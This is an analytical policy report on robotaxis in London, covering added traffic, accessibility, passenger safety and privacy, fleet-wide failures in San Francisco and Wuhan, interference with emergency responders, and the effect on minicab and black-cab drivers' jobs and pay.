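The 33% is roughly the figure for Uber and Lyft in New York, according to a modelling report from Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans. The report, covered in Streetsblog SF's *Waymo Cars Mean Way Mo' Traffic* (2026), put Waymo's empty driving in California at 0.71 miles for every mile with a passenger, compared with 0.49 for Uber and Lyft in New York. On those figures, replacing an Uber with a Waymo would mean 14.8% more driving.

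However, that compares Waymo in California with Uber in New York, where the next passenger is probably closer. Abdelhalim cites an estimate that ordinary ride-hailing cars drive more than 40% of their miles empty. If London's minicabs were empty for 40% of their miles, replacing them with robotaxis that were empty for 44% would increase total mileage by only about 7%.

Parking could matter more. Waymo's Californian cars spend about 58% of their empty time parked, and the Hunter College model assumes that each percentage-point fall in that share raises empty driving by 1.5%. Streetsblog NYC (2026) cites another study in which denying robotaxis kerb space increased their daily mileage by nearly 60%. Waymo told Streetsblog SF that its share of empty miles is falling, that kerb parking reduces it, and that its business depends on cutting empty miles. London could provide parking spaces, but would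 have to take them from other uses, such as residents' parking, loading bays or cycle stands.

### Who would ride in them?

The effect on traffic also depends on how passengers would otherwise have travelled. The table shows the extra traffic for 1,000 passenger miles, assuming that minicabs drive empty for 33% of their miles and that private cars carry one person and never drive empty.

| How passengers would have travelled | Extra miles if robotaxis are 44% empty | Extra miles if robotaxis are 33% empty |
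|---|---|---|
| All by minicab | 290 | 0 |
| All by private car | 790 | 490 |
| Half by minicab; half by bus or on foot, or not at all | 1,040 | 750 |
| All by bus or on foot, or not at all | 1,790 | 1,490 |

A robotaxi adds traffic even when it replaces a private car, because it also has to drive to its next passenger. Sharing rides would help, but Waymo's trips in California carried only 1.4 passengers on average.

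Ordinary ride-hailing offers the best clue to which trips robotaxis might replace or add. 48 Hills (2024) describes a Californian study that tracked the travel of 9,600 people and found that more than half of ride-hailing trips either replaced public transport, walking, cycling or car-pooling, or created new vehicle miles. Public transport was the most common alternative, and 5.8% of the trips would not have happened at all. Jeff Tumlin, San Francisco's former transport chief, told Mass Transit that Uber and Lyft had promised to relieve congestion when they arrived. According to the article, local studies later attributed two-thirds of a rise in the city's traffic to the two companies.

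Driverless cars might attract different passengers. Waymo's service can reduce traffic only if people give up private cars, but Streetsblog NYC found that the company offered no proof that they were doing so. Total driving in San Francisco has gone up since Waymo arrived, but Waymo may not be the cause, since population, jobs and delivery vans also affect traffic.

A review of 25 studies found that self-driving cars would increase driving, but most of the studies were simulations. *Are We Modeling but Not Measuring VMT for AVs?* (Riggs, 2026) argues that they exaggerate the increase by assuming that travel becomes much easier and cheaper. Operators also learn to reduce empty driving. According to Riggs, the share of Waymo's driving done without passengers has fallen from 63% to 44% since 2023.

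That criticism of the forecasts is fair, but the 44% was measured on a mature service and has barely changed since mid-2025. Some models may also underestimate congestion. *Reproducibility in the Control of Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand Systems* (2025) notes that most studies of how to dispatch robotaxi fleets hold journey times fixed, so they leave out the congestion that a large fleet would cause. A large fleet would probably add traffic in London, but nobody can yet say how much.

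### The mayor's targets

Vehicles drive roughly 20 billion miles a year on London's roads, and the mayor wants to cut that by 10% to 15% by 2041. If each of the 15 Wayve cars drives 40,000 miles in a year, together they will add at most about 0.003% to the total.

A larger fleet would have a more noticeable effect on traffic. In the Hunter College model, 2,000 robotaxis that replaced no existing taxi trips would add 293,800 miles a day to New York's traffic. The same fleet would add about 0.5% to London's traffic, and 10,000 cars would add about 2.7%, while the city is trying to reduce it. The effect could be greater in the busiest areas, where the cars would probably gather. Waymo objects that it has only a small share of the ride-hailing market wherever it operates, so a complete takeover is a poor assumption. Wright reports in *How will 'robotaxis' work in London?* that Wayve spoke of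 "dozens, not hundreds" of cars for the next phase.

Robotaxis driving without passengers have less effect on the mayor's 80% target for walking, cycling and public transport, because it counts people's trips. Switching from a minicab to a robotaxi doesn't change the share of trips that meet the target, but switching from a bus lowers it. Londoners make roughly 26 million trips a day, so 2,000 cars making 24 trips each would lower the share by less than 0.2 percentage points even if every passenger would otherwise have taken a bus. On these figures, traffic is the more serious problem.

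A car that stops in the wrong place can also delay other vehicles, which traffic totals don't show. Wolmar overtook a supervised test car stuck in the middle of a one-lane London street, apparently because it could not determine whether a car that was parking was in its way. A safety driver can end such a delay by taking the wheel. Without one, a single stopped car could hold up a bus carrying 60 people.

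### The Oslo alternative

Thomas Ableman, the former TfL strategy director, told the Assembly's transport committee in June that London was asking whether the cars were safe before asking whether they were useful. He pointed to Oslo, where self-driving vehicles carry the livery of Ruter, the public transport authority (Visavadia, 2026, *Driverless taxis could make London's congestion crisis worse*). He suggested that TfL could decide where such vehicles would improve transport, then hire companies to run them.

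According to an automated summary in Open Council Network's *Transport Committee* (2026), transport consultant Nick Reed told the same hearing that Oslo's way of linking suburbs to public transport could suit outer London, where the 80% target is hardest to meet. A resident of Havering or Redbridge might take a shared self-driving minibus to the station instead of driving into town. Keith Prince, the Assembly member for both boroughs, suggested trials there because people struggle to travel between suburbs.

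*The Impact of Shared Autonomous Vehicles in Microtransit Systems* (2026) simulated on-demand shuttles in two parts of Atlanta and found that automation could reduce the total distance they drove and the distance they drove empty, especially in larger fleets. But the model took the number of passengers as given, so it can't show whether those passengers would come from private cars or from existing buses.

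Outer London's low density is also a problem, because a minibus with one passenger uses as much road as a taxi. The Swiss service near Zurich attracted few passengers in its first month. Experts at the June hearing also worried about the cost of the vehicles. Oslo's approach fits the mayor's targets better than Uber's does, but it would probably need public money and is still at the trial stage. The research the London Assembly requested in December would be a sensible first step.

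### Disabled and older passengers

Minicab drivers have duties beyond driving. Under the Equality Act 2010, they must help a disabled passenger find the car, give reasonable help getting in and out, and carry the passenger's wheelchair or other mobility aid where reasonable. They can't charge extra for any of this or refuse an assistance dog, unless they have a medical exemption. A good driver may also ring the doorbell or offer an arm on an icy pavement.

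The safety drivers in the Wayve cars hold private hire licences, so they have the same duties as other private hire drivers. An older passenger who needs physical help should get as much as in any other Uber. The London Assembly Transport Committee says the cars are not wheelchair accessible, so they don't suit a passenger who has to stay in a wheelchair during the ride. Most ordinary minicabs aren't wheelchair accessible either, and passengers can still choose a black cab, so the trial does not leave anyone worse off.

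The committee noted that the companies plan to run the cars without anyone to help older or disabled people board safely. An app can unlock the doors and direct a passenger to the car, but it can't fold a wheelchair or fasten a seat belt. Where the car stops also matters more, because if it pulls up on the wrong side of a busy road, there would be no driver to get out and help the passenger cross.

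Some disabled people would gain, though. Waymo argues that its service particularly benefits blind passengers, and cites support for the technology from the American Association of People with Disabilities. A blind person who can get to the car unaided could travel alone, without the risk that a driver will illegally turn away their guide dog. People who find it difficult to talk to strangers may also like having no driver.

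*'Driverless cars don't see disabled people as people'* (Giles, 2026) reports that disabled campaigners in London worry about both safety and access, and think the technology distracts from the greater need to make public transport accessible. A lift at a station also helps people who can't afford the fare for an accessible robotaxi.

According to TaxiPoint, Hina Bokhari, a member of the Assembly's transport committee, said some operators abroad reportedly offer wheelchair users free rides, which could be a "massive threat" to London's black cabs. Free rides would benefit the passengers who got them, but if the rides drove black cabs out of business, London would lose a fleet in which every vehicle can carry a wheelchair, and the operators could later start charging.

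The national permit scheme sets no minimum number of accessible cars, but TfL could reduce these risks by asking applicants how many they will have and whether wheelchair users will wait longer than other passengers.

### Assault, illness and coercion

Passengers in a driverless car cannot be assaulted by a driver, which is a real benefit given TfL's past concerns about how Uber reported serious crimes. But there is also no driver who might notice that a passenger has collapsed, or that a frightened teenager is travelling with a much older man.

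In a driverless car, that work falls to remote staff. A button, a phone call or a camera might alert them, and they could then speak to the passenger and call an ambulance. In a British pilot scheme, they can't drive the car. An unconscious passenger can't press a button, and doing so may be dangerous for a passenger sitting next to their abuser. The companies would need some way to spot trouble that nobody reports.

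The committee did not hear convincing plans for any of these situations. The California Public Utilities Commission considered them as part of its decision on a Waymo request. Its staff asked how Waymo would stop children from travelling alone and protect passengers when the service broke down, and Waymo sent more information in May (Huneycutt, 2026). The DVSA could question companies in the same way before it grants a permit.

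Remote help can also fail when passengers most need it. On 31 March 2026, many of Baidu's driverless cars stopped on the roads of Wuhan, in central China. A passenger named Lu spent nearly two hours in a car that had stopped in the middle of a ring road, with lorries passing on both sides, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*. The car's emergency system didn't work, and calls to the number on the screen kept cutting off. According to GDN Online, a police officer said the doors would open, but some passengers were too afraid of the traffic to get out.

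### Cameras and privacy

With no driver to watch over passengers, the obvious safeguard is an interior camera, but a camera that can record an assault also films passengers kissing, crying or reading medical letters. A company could reduce the intrusion by recording only after an alert, but it might miss the start of an attack. It could instead record everything, delete the footage quickly and restrict who can watch it. TfL could make its guidance more useful by stating which approach it expects.

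A robotaxi's outside cameras film pedestrians and front doors all day, so they affect people who never agreed to ride. Companies keep some of the footage to train their software. This already applies to the 15 Wayve cars. Experts at the June hearing also raised the security risks of Chinese-made cars collecting data on London's streets, which is relevant to Baidu's plans with Uber and Lyft. British police can seize a driverless car's data under the same powers they use for other vehicles, and the Department for Transport warns officers that it may contain more personal information.

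### When a whole fleet stops

Human drivers make their mistakes separately. Robotaxis share software and a control centre, so one fault can stop hundreds of cars at once.

San Francisco had such a failure on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of the city. The fullest account, SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), reports that Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area, which made a total of 1,593 stops lasting more than two minutes. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, confused stops with vehicles when it gave a figure of more than 1,500 stalled cars.

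The cars resumed by themselves after 96% of the stoppages, but staff or first responders had to retrieve at least 63. One stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Others got in the way of firefighters, including a crew heading to the substation. One public transport vehicle waited 41 minutes behind a stationary car. The city identified 42 incidents involving robotaxis that afternoon and evening, up from six the previous Saturday, and believes it missed many more.

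Waymo's cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. During a major power failure, they crossed 7,000 dark signals, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). Smart Cities Dive explains that the requests for confirmation overwhelmed the remote staff. If 800 cars asked at the same moment and 20 people each answered one request a minute, the last car would wait 40 minutes.

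Emergency dispatchers also had to wait. They made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. Waymo apologised at a hearing in March. It said it had changed its software, trained more hotline staff and started to prioritise urgent problems, but would not disclose how many remote workers it has per car. Without that number, the city can't tell whether Waymo would handle another power cut better.

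Police in Wuhan began receiving reports of blocked roads at 8.57pm, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Gioino (2026) reported that more than 100 robotaxis had stopped, some on elevated roads. A few weeks later, the Chinese government suspended new approvals.

### Ambulances and police cordons

A single car can also do serious harm. After a mass shooting in Austin on 1 March 2026, a Waymo stopped in the middle of a street and blocked an ambulance on its way to the victims. The ambulance service's commander, Roger Patterson, told city committees that the ambulance had to take another route, according to The Austin Chronicle. Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026) reported that the car had been collecting a passenger nearby. Austin had logged 230 problems with self-driving cars, few of them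 accidents, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

By July, NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, had found a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders. Some drove straight into emergency scenes or failed to recognise flares and smoke. NHTSA's administrator said such scenes could not be excused as rare "edge cases" and gave companies until the end of the month to explain their fixes (Axios, *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses*, 2026). California imposed a freeway ban in November after a Waymo failed to recognise a police blockade, and the company then stopped using freeways in the rest of the country too (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

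These incidents occurred on a small fraction of millions of trips. Human drivers block ambulances too, but they will usually move within seconds if a paramedic shouts at them.

### What British crews should do

The Department for Transport published guidance for first responders in March 2026. It covers only driverless pilot schemes, so it doesn't apply to the Wayve cars, whose drivers must respond to sirens and police signals like any other driver.

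A driverless car must be able to interpret blue lights, sirens and hand signals, and the VCA will check this as part of the safety case. The ministry expects companies to provide training and an emergency contact, and recommends that the contact be available whenever the cars are on the road or parked in public. An officer who takes manual control is liable for the car's movements until they hand it back.

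The cars don't need outside markings, so a firefighter might not realise at first that a car has no driver. The ministry suggests that companies give crews a list of number plates, and police can check the official vehicle database, but either check could take time at a fire. Crews may also find it hard to remember how to handle every company's cars. NACTO's *Robotaxis Aren’t Coming, They’re Here* (2026), a guide for North American city officials, predicts that this problem will become overwhelming as fleets grow.

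The larger weakness is the emergency contact, because the British guidance sets no maximum time for answering a call or clearing a blocked road. San Francisco had a hotline too, and its dispatchers spent most of their time on hold. The city has asked its regulators to require emergency plans that expand as each fleet grows, and to make companies test those plans in exercises with the city. London could ask for the same before the first driverless cars arrive, including a drill in which the whole fleet stops at once.

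## What could robotaxis do to drivers' jobs and pay?

Every car in the Wayve trial still needs a licensed driver, so the trial does not take work away from London's drivers. If all 15 cars ran 16 hours a day, they would provide work for about 42 full-time drivers. A driverless fleet of thousands would take work away, and drivers would probably first notice longer waits between bookings and lower pay. Figures from American cities are consistent with this, but nobody has yet separated the effect of robotaxis from other changes there.

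### Who drives for hire in London?

London had 111,263 licensed private hire drivers in late July 2026 (TaxiPoint, *HUGE RISE*, 2026) and 15,978 black-cab drivers in April (TaxiPoint, *London taxi driver numbers fall further despite rise in new applicants*, 2026). Some licence holders drive only occasionally. Kersley counted 45,000 drivers on Uber, about 40% of the private hire total. They would probably feel the effects first, since robotaxis will compete for the same bookings on the same app.

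The minicab trade already gained more than 6,200 drivers between the end of March and late July. TaxiPoint's *TfL licensed London private hire driver numbers surge past 110,000* (2026) says that each driver will have less work unless demand grows as fast, and that drivers already complain of longer waits. Pay could therefore fall over the next few years even if robotaxis never run without a driver.

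The Department for Transport's *Taxi and Private Hire Vehicle Statistics* (2020) reported that 83% of drivers in England were self-employed and 98% were men. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that Uber's drivers were "workers", a status between employee and self-employed that brings the minimum wage and holiday pay. A driver who stopped getting bookings would get no redundancy pay, because workers are not entitled to it, and might still owe money on the car.

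Estimates of drivers' earnings are disputed. University of Oxford researchers and Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps workers obtain their data, analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 British Uber drivers. Gross pay fell from £22.20 to £19.06 an hour after Uber introduced "dynamic pay", which varies drivers' pay from trip to trip, according to Workplace Journal's *Uber drivers face more unpaid hours under dynamic pay system study reveals* (2025). Uber's share of the fare rose from about 25% to 29%, according to the University of Oxford's *New Oxford research reveals Uber's algorithmic pricing leaves drivers and passengers* (2025). The drivers volunteered their records, so they may have been unhappier with their pay than most. Uber rejected the study, as TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025) reported.

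Those hourly figures do not include the cost of the car. An earlier study, based on Uber's records and a survey of 1,001 drivers, estimated that the median London Uber driver earned about £11 an hour after that cost (Oxford Martin School, 2018). Most of the drivers surveyed said they valued flexibility more than a salary or fixed hours, so they may not see salaried jobs as a good replacement.

Car costs are high and largely fixed. The average British driver in the *National Taxi and Private Hire Driver Survey 2024/25* worked 48 hours a week and spent £1,500 a year on insurance and £2,700 on maintenance. That comes to nearly £2 an hour, not counting fuel, charging, rent or loan payments. Buying a car may soon cost more too. Under a proposal in TfL's *Transport for London sets out ambition for all new private hire vehicles* (2026), most minicabs new to licensing would have to be fully electric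 from July 2028. A driver who took out a five-year loan for one that summer would be relying on steady work until 2033.

Black-cab drivers tend to be better off and much older than private hire drivers. Among those who told TfL their household income, almost three in ten black-cab drivers were in the top band, £47,850 or more, compared with fewer than one in ten private hire drivers, according to TaxiPoint's *Knowledge pays off as taxi drivers outpace private hire in household earnings*. But 59% of black-cab drivers and 36% of private hire drivers gave no figure, so the true gap could be quite different.

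In January 2026, 59% of London's taxi drivers were 56 or over and 64 people, or 0.4%, were 30 or under, according to TaxiPoint's *THE TRADE IS RETIRING* (2026). About 20% of private hire drivers were 56 or over. Many of today's taxi drivers may therefore retire before a large driverless fleet arrives. People starting the Knowledge now have the most to lose. Learning it usually takes three to four years and renting a cab costs around £400 a week, and they would expect to earn back the time and money they put in over decades.

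### How would robotaxis lower drivers' pay?

A company pays for a robotaxi even when it is empty, so it has a strong reason to send a nearby robotaxi to a passenger before a human driver. Drivers would get the bookings the robotaxis could not take. There would still be plenty on a Friday night, when every car is busy, but fewer on a Tuesday afternoon. Drivers might also get more trips to the edge of the city, with a long empty drive back. If robotaxi companies cut fares to win passengers, drivers' remaining trips would also pay less.

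Because many costs are fixed, take-home pay would fall faster than the number of trips. Suppose a driver brings in £19.06 an hour before costs, and spends £5 on fixed costs such as insurance and car rental and £2 on costs that depend on distance. That leaves £12.06. If robotaxis take 5% of the trips, the driver brings in £18.11 and keeps £11.21, a fall of 7%. If they take 25%, the driver keeps about £7.80, a fall of 35%. Many drivers would quit or cut their hours before pay fell that far, leaving more work for the others.

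Uber could also suffer if drivers leave. A robotaxi fleet sized for average demand would be too small at peak times, so Uber will need human drivers then until it has far more robotaxis. Drivers who can't earn enough during the rest of the week may not be available. A working paper by Francisco Castro, Jian Gao and Sébastien Martin suggests that a badly managed transition could mean both lower income for drivers and worse service for passengers, according to UCLA Anderson Review. Uber therefore has a commercial reason to keep sharing bookings with drivers for some years, though that reason weakens as the fleet grows.

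Robotaxis could also attract new passengers. *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (2026) offers evidence from the American company Lyft, where people opened the app more often and completed more of the rides they requested when drivers supplied more hours. Shorter waits presumably made the service more attractive. Human drivers got the extra work at Lyft, but with robotaxis they would benefit only if some of the new passengers rode in their cars.

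### How many drivers could a fleet replace?

A robotaxi that runs 16 hours a day, seven days a week, is on the road for 112 hours a week, 2.8 times as long as a full-time driver working 40 hours. Trip counts give a similar ratio. Waymo's cars in Los Angeles and San Francisco make at most about 24 trips a day, or 168 a week, while the average driver in the British survey carried 66 fares a week. By that measure, each car does the work of about two and a half drivers.

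The next table uses the 2.8 figure but varies the fleet size and the share of robotaxi trips that don't replace a minicab or taxi trip.

| Driverless cars | Full-time drivers' work replaced if no trips are new | If a quarter are new | If half are new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 32 | 21 |
| 500 | 1,400 | 1,050 | 700 |
| 2,000 | 5,600 | 4,200 | 2,800 |
| 10,000 | 28,000 | 21,000 | 14,000 |

Two thousand cars could do the work of 5,600 full-time drivers, equal to 5% of London's private hire drivers. Ten thousand cars could do the work of 25%. More people than these figures suggest would be affected, because many drivers work part-time. If Uber ran all 2,000 cars and they took trips only from its own drivers, 5,600 would be about 12% of the drivers on its London app.

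The figures measure lost work, not redundancies. London could lose 5,600 full-time drivers, or keep all its drivers on shorter hours and lower pay. The second outcome is more likely at first because Uber does not normally give its drivers fixed shifts.

A driverless service also creates jobs charging, cleaning and repairing the cars and helping them remotely. In the United States, some former Lyft drivers now clean and service Waymos, according to *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords* (Landymore, 2026). There would be far fewer of these jobs than driving jobs. Even if a fleet of 2,000 cars needed one new worker for every two cars, it would employ only 1,000 people while replacing the work of up to 5,600. Depot staff would have to work near the cars, but companies could put remote staff in another city or country. Some drivers might welcome a regular wage,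 though others would miss choosing their own hours.

### What has happened to drivers in American cities?

Waymo has taken a substantial part of the market in its oldest cities. The research firm YipitData estimated that robotaxis made up 15% of spending on rides in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16% in Phoenix, as Darth Sahara (2026) reported in *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США*. The London Assembly Transport Committee cites unofficial estimates from 2025 that Waymo made about one in four ride-hailing trips in San Francisco. This higher figure may cover only the part of the area where Waymo's cars ran.

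Most of the evidence on drivers comes from Gridwise, an American company that collects data from drivers and sells analysis of it. Gridwise Analytics (2026) compared five cities that had robotaxis (Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco) with the United States as a whole, from the start of 2024 to the end of 2025. Human drivers' trips per hour fell by 5.32% in the five cities and by 2.56% nationally, so about half of the fall in those cities would be expected even without robotaxis.

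Pay figures for a shorter period show a wider gap. Between July 2024 and July 2025, hourly pay rose 1.0% nationally but fell 3.8% in Phoenix, 4.7% in Los Angeles, 5.3% in Austin and 6.9% in San Francisco, according to The Rideshare Guy's *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay*. Robotaxis seem unlikely to explain all of these declines. Waymo began carrying Uber's passengers in Austin only in March 2025, with a small fleet, yet pay fell further there than in Phoenix, where Waymo had run a driverless service for years.

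Uber and Lyft may have reduced the effect. Over the two years, the share of the fare they kept fell by 17.6% in the robotaxi cities and rose by 6.9% nationally, according to Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever*. Bonuses per trip rose by 186%, compared with 41% nationally. This would make sense if the companies were paying more to keep drivers who were getting fewer trips. But The Rideshare Guy reports that the companies had cut incentives heavily in some of these cities by mid-2025. Both could be true if the companies later raised bonuses again, or if bonuses fell in some cities and rose in others.

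Drivers in Los Angeles have worked less and earned less in total since Waymo arrived, according to *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026), which also uses Gridwise data. They may have worked less because they couldn't find enough trips, or because they had found better jobs elsewhere.

Gridwise acknowledges that its comparison of market trends cannot isolate the effect of robotaxis. The five cities differ from the rest of the country in other ways, and might have gained more new drivers or lost more office workers and tourists. Drivers who share their data with Gridwise may not be typical. A better study would compare similar cities before and after robotaxis arrived, or similar neighbourhoods inside and outside a service area. For now, the most plausible reading is that robotaxis have modestly reduced drivers' hourly pay, but the size of the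 reduction is uncertain.

There is less evidence from China. Taxi drivers in Wuhan complained in 2024 that Baidu's cheap driverless rides were taking their customers, but there does not appear to be a published study of their earnings. They were also competing with large numbers of human ride-hailing drivers, so their complaints alone cannot show how much of any loss the robotaxis caused.

### Did Uber reduce taxi drivers' earnings?

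The arrival of Uber is the closest precedent, and economists have studied it with better methods. Uber reached American cities at different times, so *Drivers of Disruption?* (2018), by Thor Berger, Chinchih Chen and Carl Benedikt Frey, could compare how taxi drivers' earnings changed in cities that had Uber and cities that did not have it yet. Existing drivers' earnings fell by about 10% in cities with Uber relative to the others, but they did not work fewer hours in total.

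TfL's *Licensing information* (2025) shows how driver numbers changed in London, where Uber launched in 2012. The last row adds TaxiPoint's figures for 2026.

| Year | Private hire drivers | Taxi drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 2009/10 | 59,191 | 24,914 |
| 2013/14 | 65,656 | 25,538 |
| 2016/17 | 117,712 | 24,487 |
| 2019/20 | 111,766 | 22,337 |
| 2024/25 | 106,468 | 16,676 |
| 2026 | 111,263 (July) | 15,978 (April) |

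The number of private hire drivers rose by 79% in the three years to 2016/17, while the number of taxi drivers fell by only 4%. Two-thirds of the taxi trade's losses since 2013/14 came after 2019/20, during and after the pandemic. Most of the decline therefore came years after cabbies first faced a cheaper competitor, as drivers retired or gave up and few young people replaced them. The table does not show how much of the decline was due to Uber or what the remaining drivers earned.

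Robotaxis could be harder on drivers than Uber's arrival was. Uber took customers from black cabs, but it also created tens of thousands of driving jobs in London, and cabbies could easily switch to them. A driverless fleet takes passengers without needing new drivers, so the drivers it displaces will have to look for a different kind of work.

Black cab drivers have some protection because they pick up passengers at ranks and on the street. But many also rely on app bookings, and a national permit could in principle cover driverless cars that people hail. If the government let robotaxis use taxi ranks, it would weaken cabbies' position considerably.

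### How reliable are the British job forecasts?

Heidi Alexander said as transport secretary that self-driving vehicles would create 38,000 jobs by the middle of the next decade. The government had already used this figure in 2022, alongside a forecast that 40% of new cars sold in Britain could have self-driving capabilities by 2035. Wolmar objects that the jobs figure came from a "hapless consultancy report" and that thousands of drivers would surely lose their jobs.

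The promised national gain in jobs covers the whole self-driving industry, including private cars, so it is not a forecast of jobs at robotaxi companies. The figure also doesn't appear to subtract the driving jobs that might disappear. Ten thousand robotaxis in London could replace the work of 28,000 full-time drivers, equal to nearly three-quarters of the promised gain. The new jobs would also go to different people, since a laid-off driver is unlikely to become a software engineer.

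When the government opened applications for driverless pilots in May, it promised "thousands of jobs" but did not give a net figure either. In the same announcement, Mike Hawes of the Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders (SMMT), the carmakers' trade body, said automated passenger services would be worth about £3.7 billion a year in Britain by 2040.

That sales forecast also has implications for jobs. If the average fare were £15 and each car made 24 trips a day, about 28,000 robotaxis would earn £3.7 billion a year, and they could do the work of some 79,000 full-time drivers. Drivers would lose less work if many of the trips were new or if much of the money came from self-driving buses. Still, the industry cannot reach its forecast without carrying a great many people whom drivers might otherwise have carried. The SMMT's larger estimate, a £66 billion economic benefit by 2040, is even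 less useful for judging drivers' prospects, because it covers self-driving vehicles of all kinds and some of the benefit would go to passengers and carmakers.

The committee's call for evidence mentioned a warning that robotaxis could put the livelihoods of more than 380,000 licensed drivers at risk, citing a Telegraph article with "a million job losses" in its headline. That figure is roughly the size of the whole trade, so it is an estimate of how many people could be affected, with no date, fleet size or share of trips attached. The Department for Transport's *Taxi and private hire vehicle statistics, England* (2026) reports 417,300 driver licences in England alone, though some people hold more than one.

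According to Open Council Network, experts at the Assembly's hearing on 9 June thought that the government's economic projections might be too optimistic and that American technology companies could collect most of the gains. Who gains depends partly on whose software London's robotaxis use, because more of the engineering jobs would be in Britain with Wayve's than with Waymo's. The effect on drivers would be much the same with either.

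### What do drivers, Uber and TfL want?

The unions agree that drivers need protection but disagree about how strongly to oppose robotaxis. The App Drivers' and Couriers' Union (ADCU) told PHTM in June that it was "not against new technology", but wanted TfL to halt the trial until it had answered the union's questions. The union asked how companies would employ and pay safety drivers, and warned that these arrangements could become a new way to exploit them. It also feared that more vehicles would saturate the market and put people off joining the trade. Uber and Wayve do not appear to have published the safety drivers' pay or contracts.

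The Independent Workers' Union of Great Britain (IWGB) is more hostile. TaxiPoint's *DRIVERLESS RIDEHAIL* reports that IWGB members repeatedly interrupted the Assembly committee on 24 June as it questioned Waymo and Wayve, until security officers removed them. Rez Kamyabi, a private hire driver for more than ten years, said the plans could put tens of thousands of drivers out of work. The union's president, Alex Marshall, said they threatened more than 100,000 jobs. For that many to be lost, robotaxis would have to replace almost the whole private hire trade. Marshall also said drivers in Texas had already halted the rollout there, but by September Waymo was carrying passengers in four Texan cities.

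Protesters complained that the committee had not invited drivers to speak. Caroline Russell, the chair, replied that members had heard from private hire drivers the previous week and wanted to put the drivers' points to the companies, according to Newham Citizen's *Taxi drivers disrupt London Assembly inquiry into autonomous vehicles*. Elly Baker, another member, said drivers still felt that the authorities weren't listening.

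GMB, which has represented Uber drivers under an agreement with the company since 2021, wants the DfT and TfL to plan drivers' retraining and redeployment before the robotaxi rollout begins, according to GMB London. It also argues that disabled passengers often rely on help and reassurance from a human driver, which is an argument for keeping some of the jobs as well as compensating people who lose theirs.

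Black-cab drivers have also questioned the cars' effect on their trade, according to IBTimes UK's *15,000 Black Cabs, 105,000 Drivers* (2026). Their interests differ from those of minicab drivers in one respect, because a limit on robotaxis that also limited minicabs would suit many black-cab drivers.

Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said in 2025 that the company would have more drivers and couriers over the next five to seven years because it was growing so fast, but that drivers being replaced would become a real issue in 10 to 15 years. His forecast covered Uber's business worldwide, including food delivery, so minicab drivers could still lose work sooner in a city where driverless cars arrive early.

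Sadiq Khan has called the drivers' future a "huge question" and has given their livelihoods as one reason for wanting a cap on robotaxis. The outcomes TfL said in 2025 that it wants from self-driving vehicles cover safety, efficiency, access, the environment, and passengers' protection and privacy, but not jobs. It is unclear whether TfL could lawfully refuse consent just to protect drivers' incomes, because under the government's guidance it should mainly consider transport policy. A refusal based on congestion would probably be easier to defend.

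### Would retraining, a levy or a slower rollout help?

In its October report, the London Assembly Transport Committee said private hire drivers were "desperately worried" and asked TfL to seek a fair transition and funding for them. In June, witnesses had suggested retraining drivers and phasing in robotaxis. According to Highways News' *Robotaxis*, an Assembly member has also asked the mayor to have the city's AI taskforce, or a parallel group, assess the risk to drivers and plan how to protect them. None of these proposals has a budget yet.

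Retraining can work, but usually slowly. *What Works?* (2018), by David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber, combined the results of more than 200 studies of employment programmes. On average, the programmes had almost no effect in the first year, but results improved two or three years after people finished, especially for programmes that taught skills. Women and the long-term unemployed gained most, and older workers gained less than other groups. That is discouraging for drivers, who are overwhelmingly male and, among black-cab drivers, mostly over 55.

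Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan (2005) studied American workers who had lost long-held jobs, a group closer to displaced drivers. A year at a community college raised men's long-term earnings by about 9%, which is worthwhile but may not make up for a lost career. Drivers would also need something to live on during the course, and self-employed people have no employer to support them. A grant towards living costs could matter as much as free tuition.

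A levy on robotaxi trips could raise the money. At £1 a trip, 2,000 cars making 24 trips a day would raise about £17.5 million a year. That is roughly £3,100 for each of the 5,600 full-time drivers whose work the cars could replace, enough for a short course but far less than a year's income. Passengers would pay some of the levy through higher fares, which would also slow the growth of the fleet.

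New South Wales in Australia introduced a similar charge in 2018, with A$1 added to taxi and ride-hailing trips to fund an A$250 million package for the taxi industry. Much of the help went to people who owned taxi licences rather than those who only drove the cabs. London would have to decide early whether its money was for drivers, vehicle owners or both. TfL cannot attach a levy to its consent, so a levy would probably require new legislation or a voluntary agreement with the companies.

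With a slower rollout, more of the fall in driver numbers would come from people who were leaving anyway. In two successive weeks in July 2026, TfL issued 585 and 701 new private hire driver licences, but the number of licensed drivers rose by only 365 and 595, so about 220 drivers left in the first week and 106 in the second. If that pace is typical, roughly 8,500 leave each year. If they had all driven full-time, 3,000 driverless cars could do their work, so London might add up to that many cars a year without pushing out existing drivers, provided nobody new joined the trade.

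But far more people are joining the trade than leaving it, and TfL has to license any applicant who meets its requirements, so a cap on robotaxis alone would not protect drivers' pay. TfL could at least publish how many driverless cars it expects each year, so that people know before they borrow money for an electric car or spend three years learning the Knowledge.

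## Can the service make money?

The London trial almost certainly loses money, because Uber charges ordinary fares for cars that need extra equipment and still have a paid driver. On the estimates below, removing the driver would cut the cost of a paid mile by about two-thirds, to roughly what Uber now pays a human driver for the same mile. A driverless service could therefore make a profit, but only if its cars stay busy and each remote worker can look after many of them.

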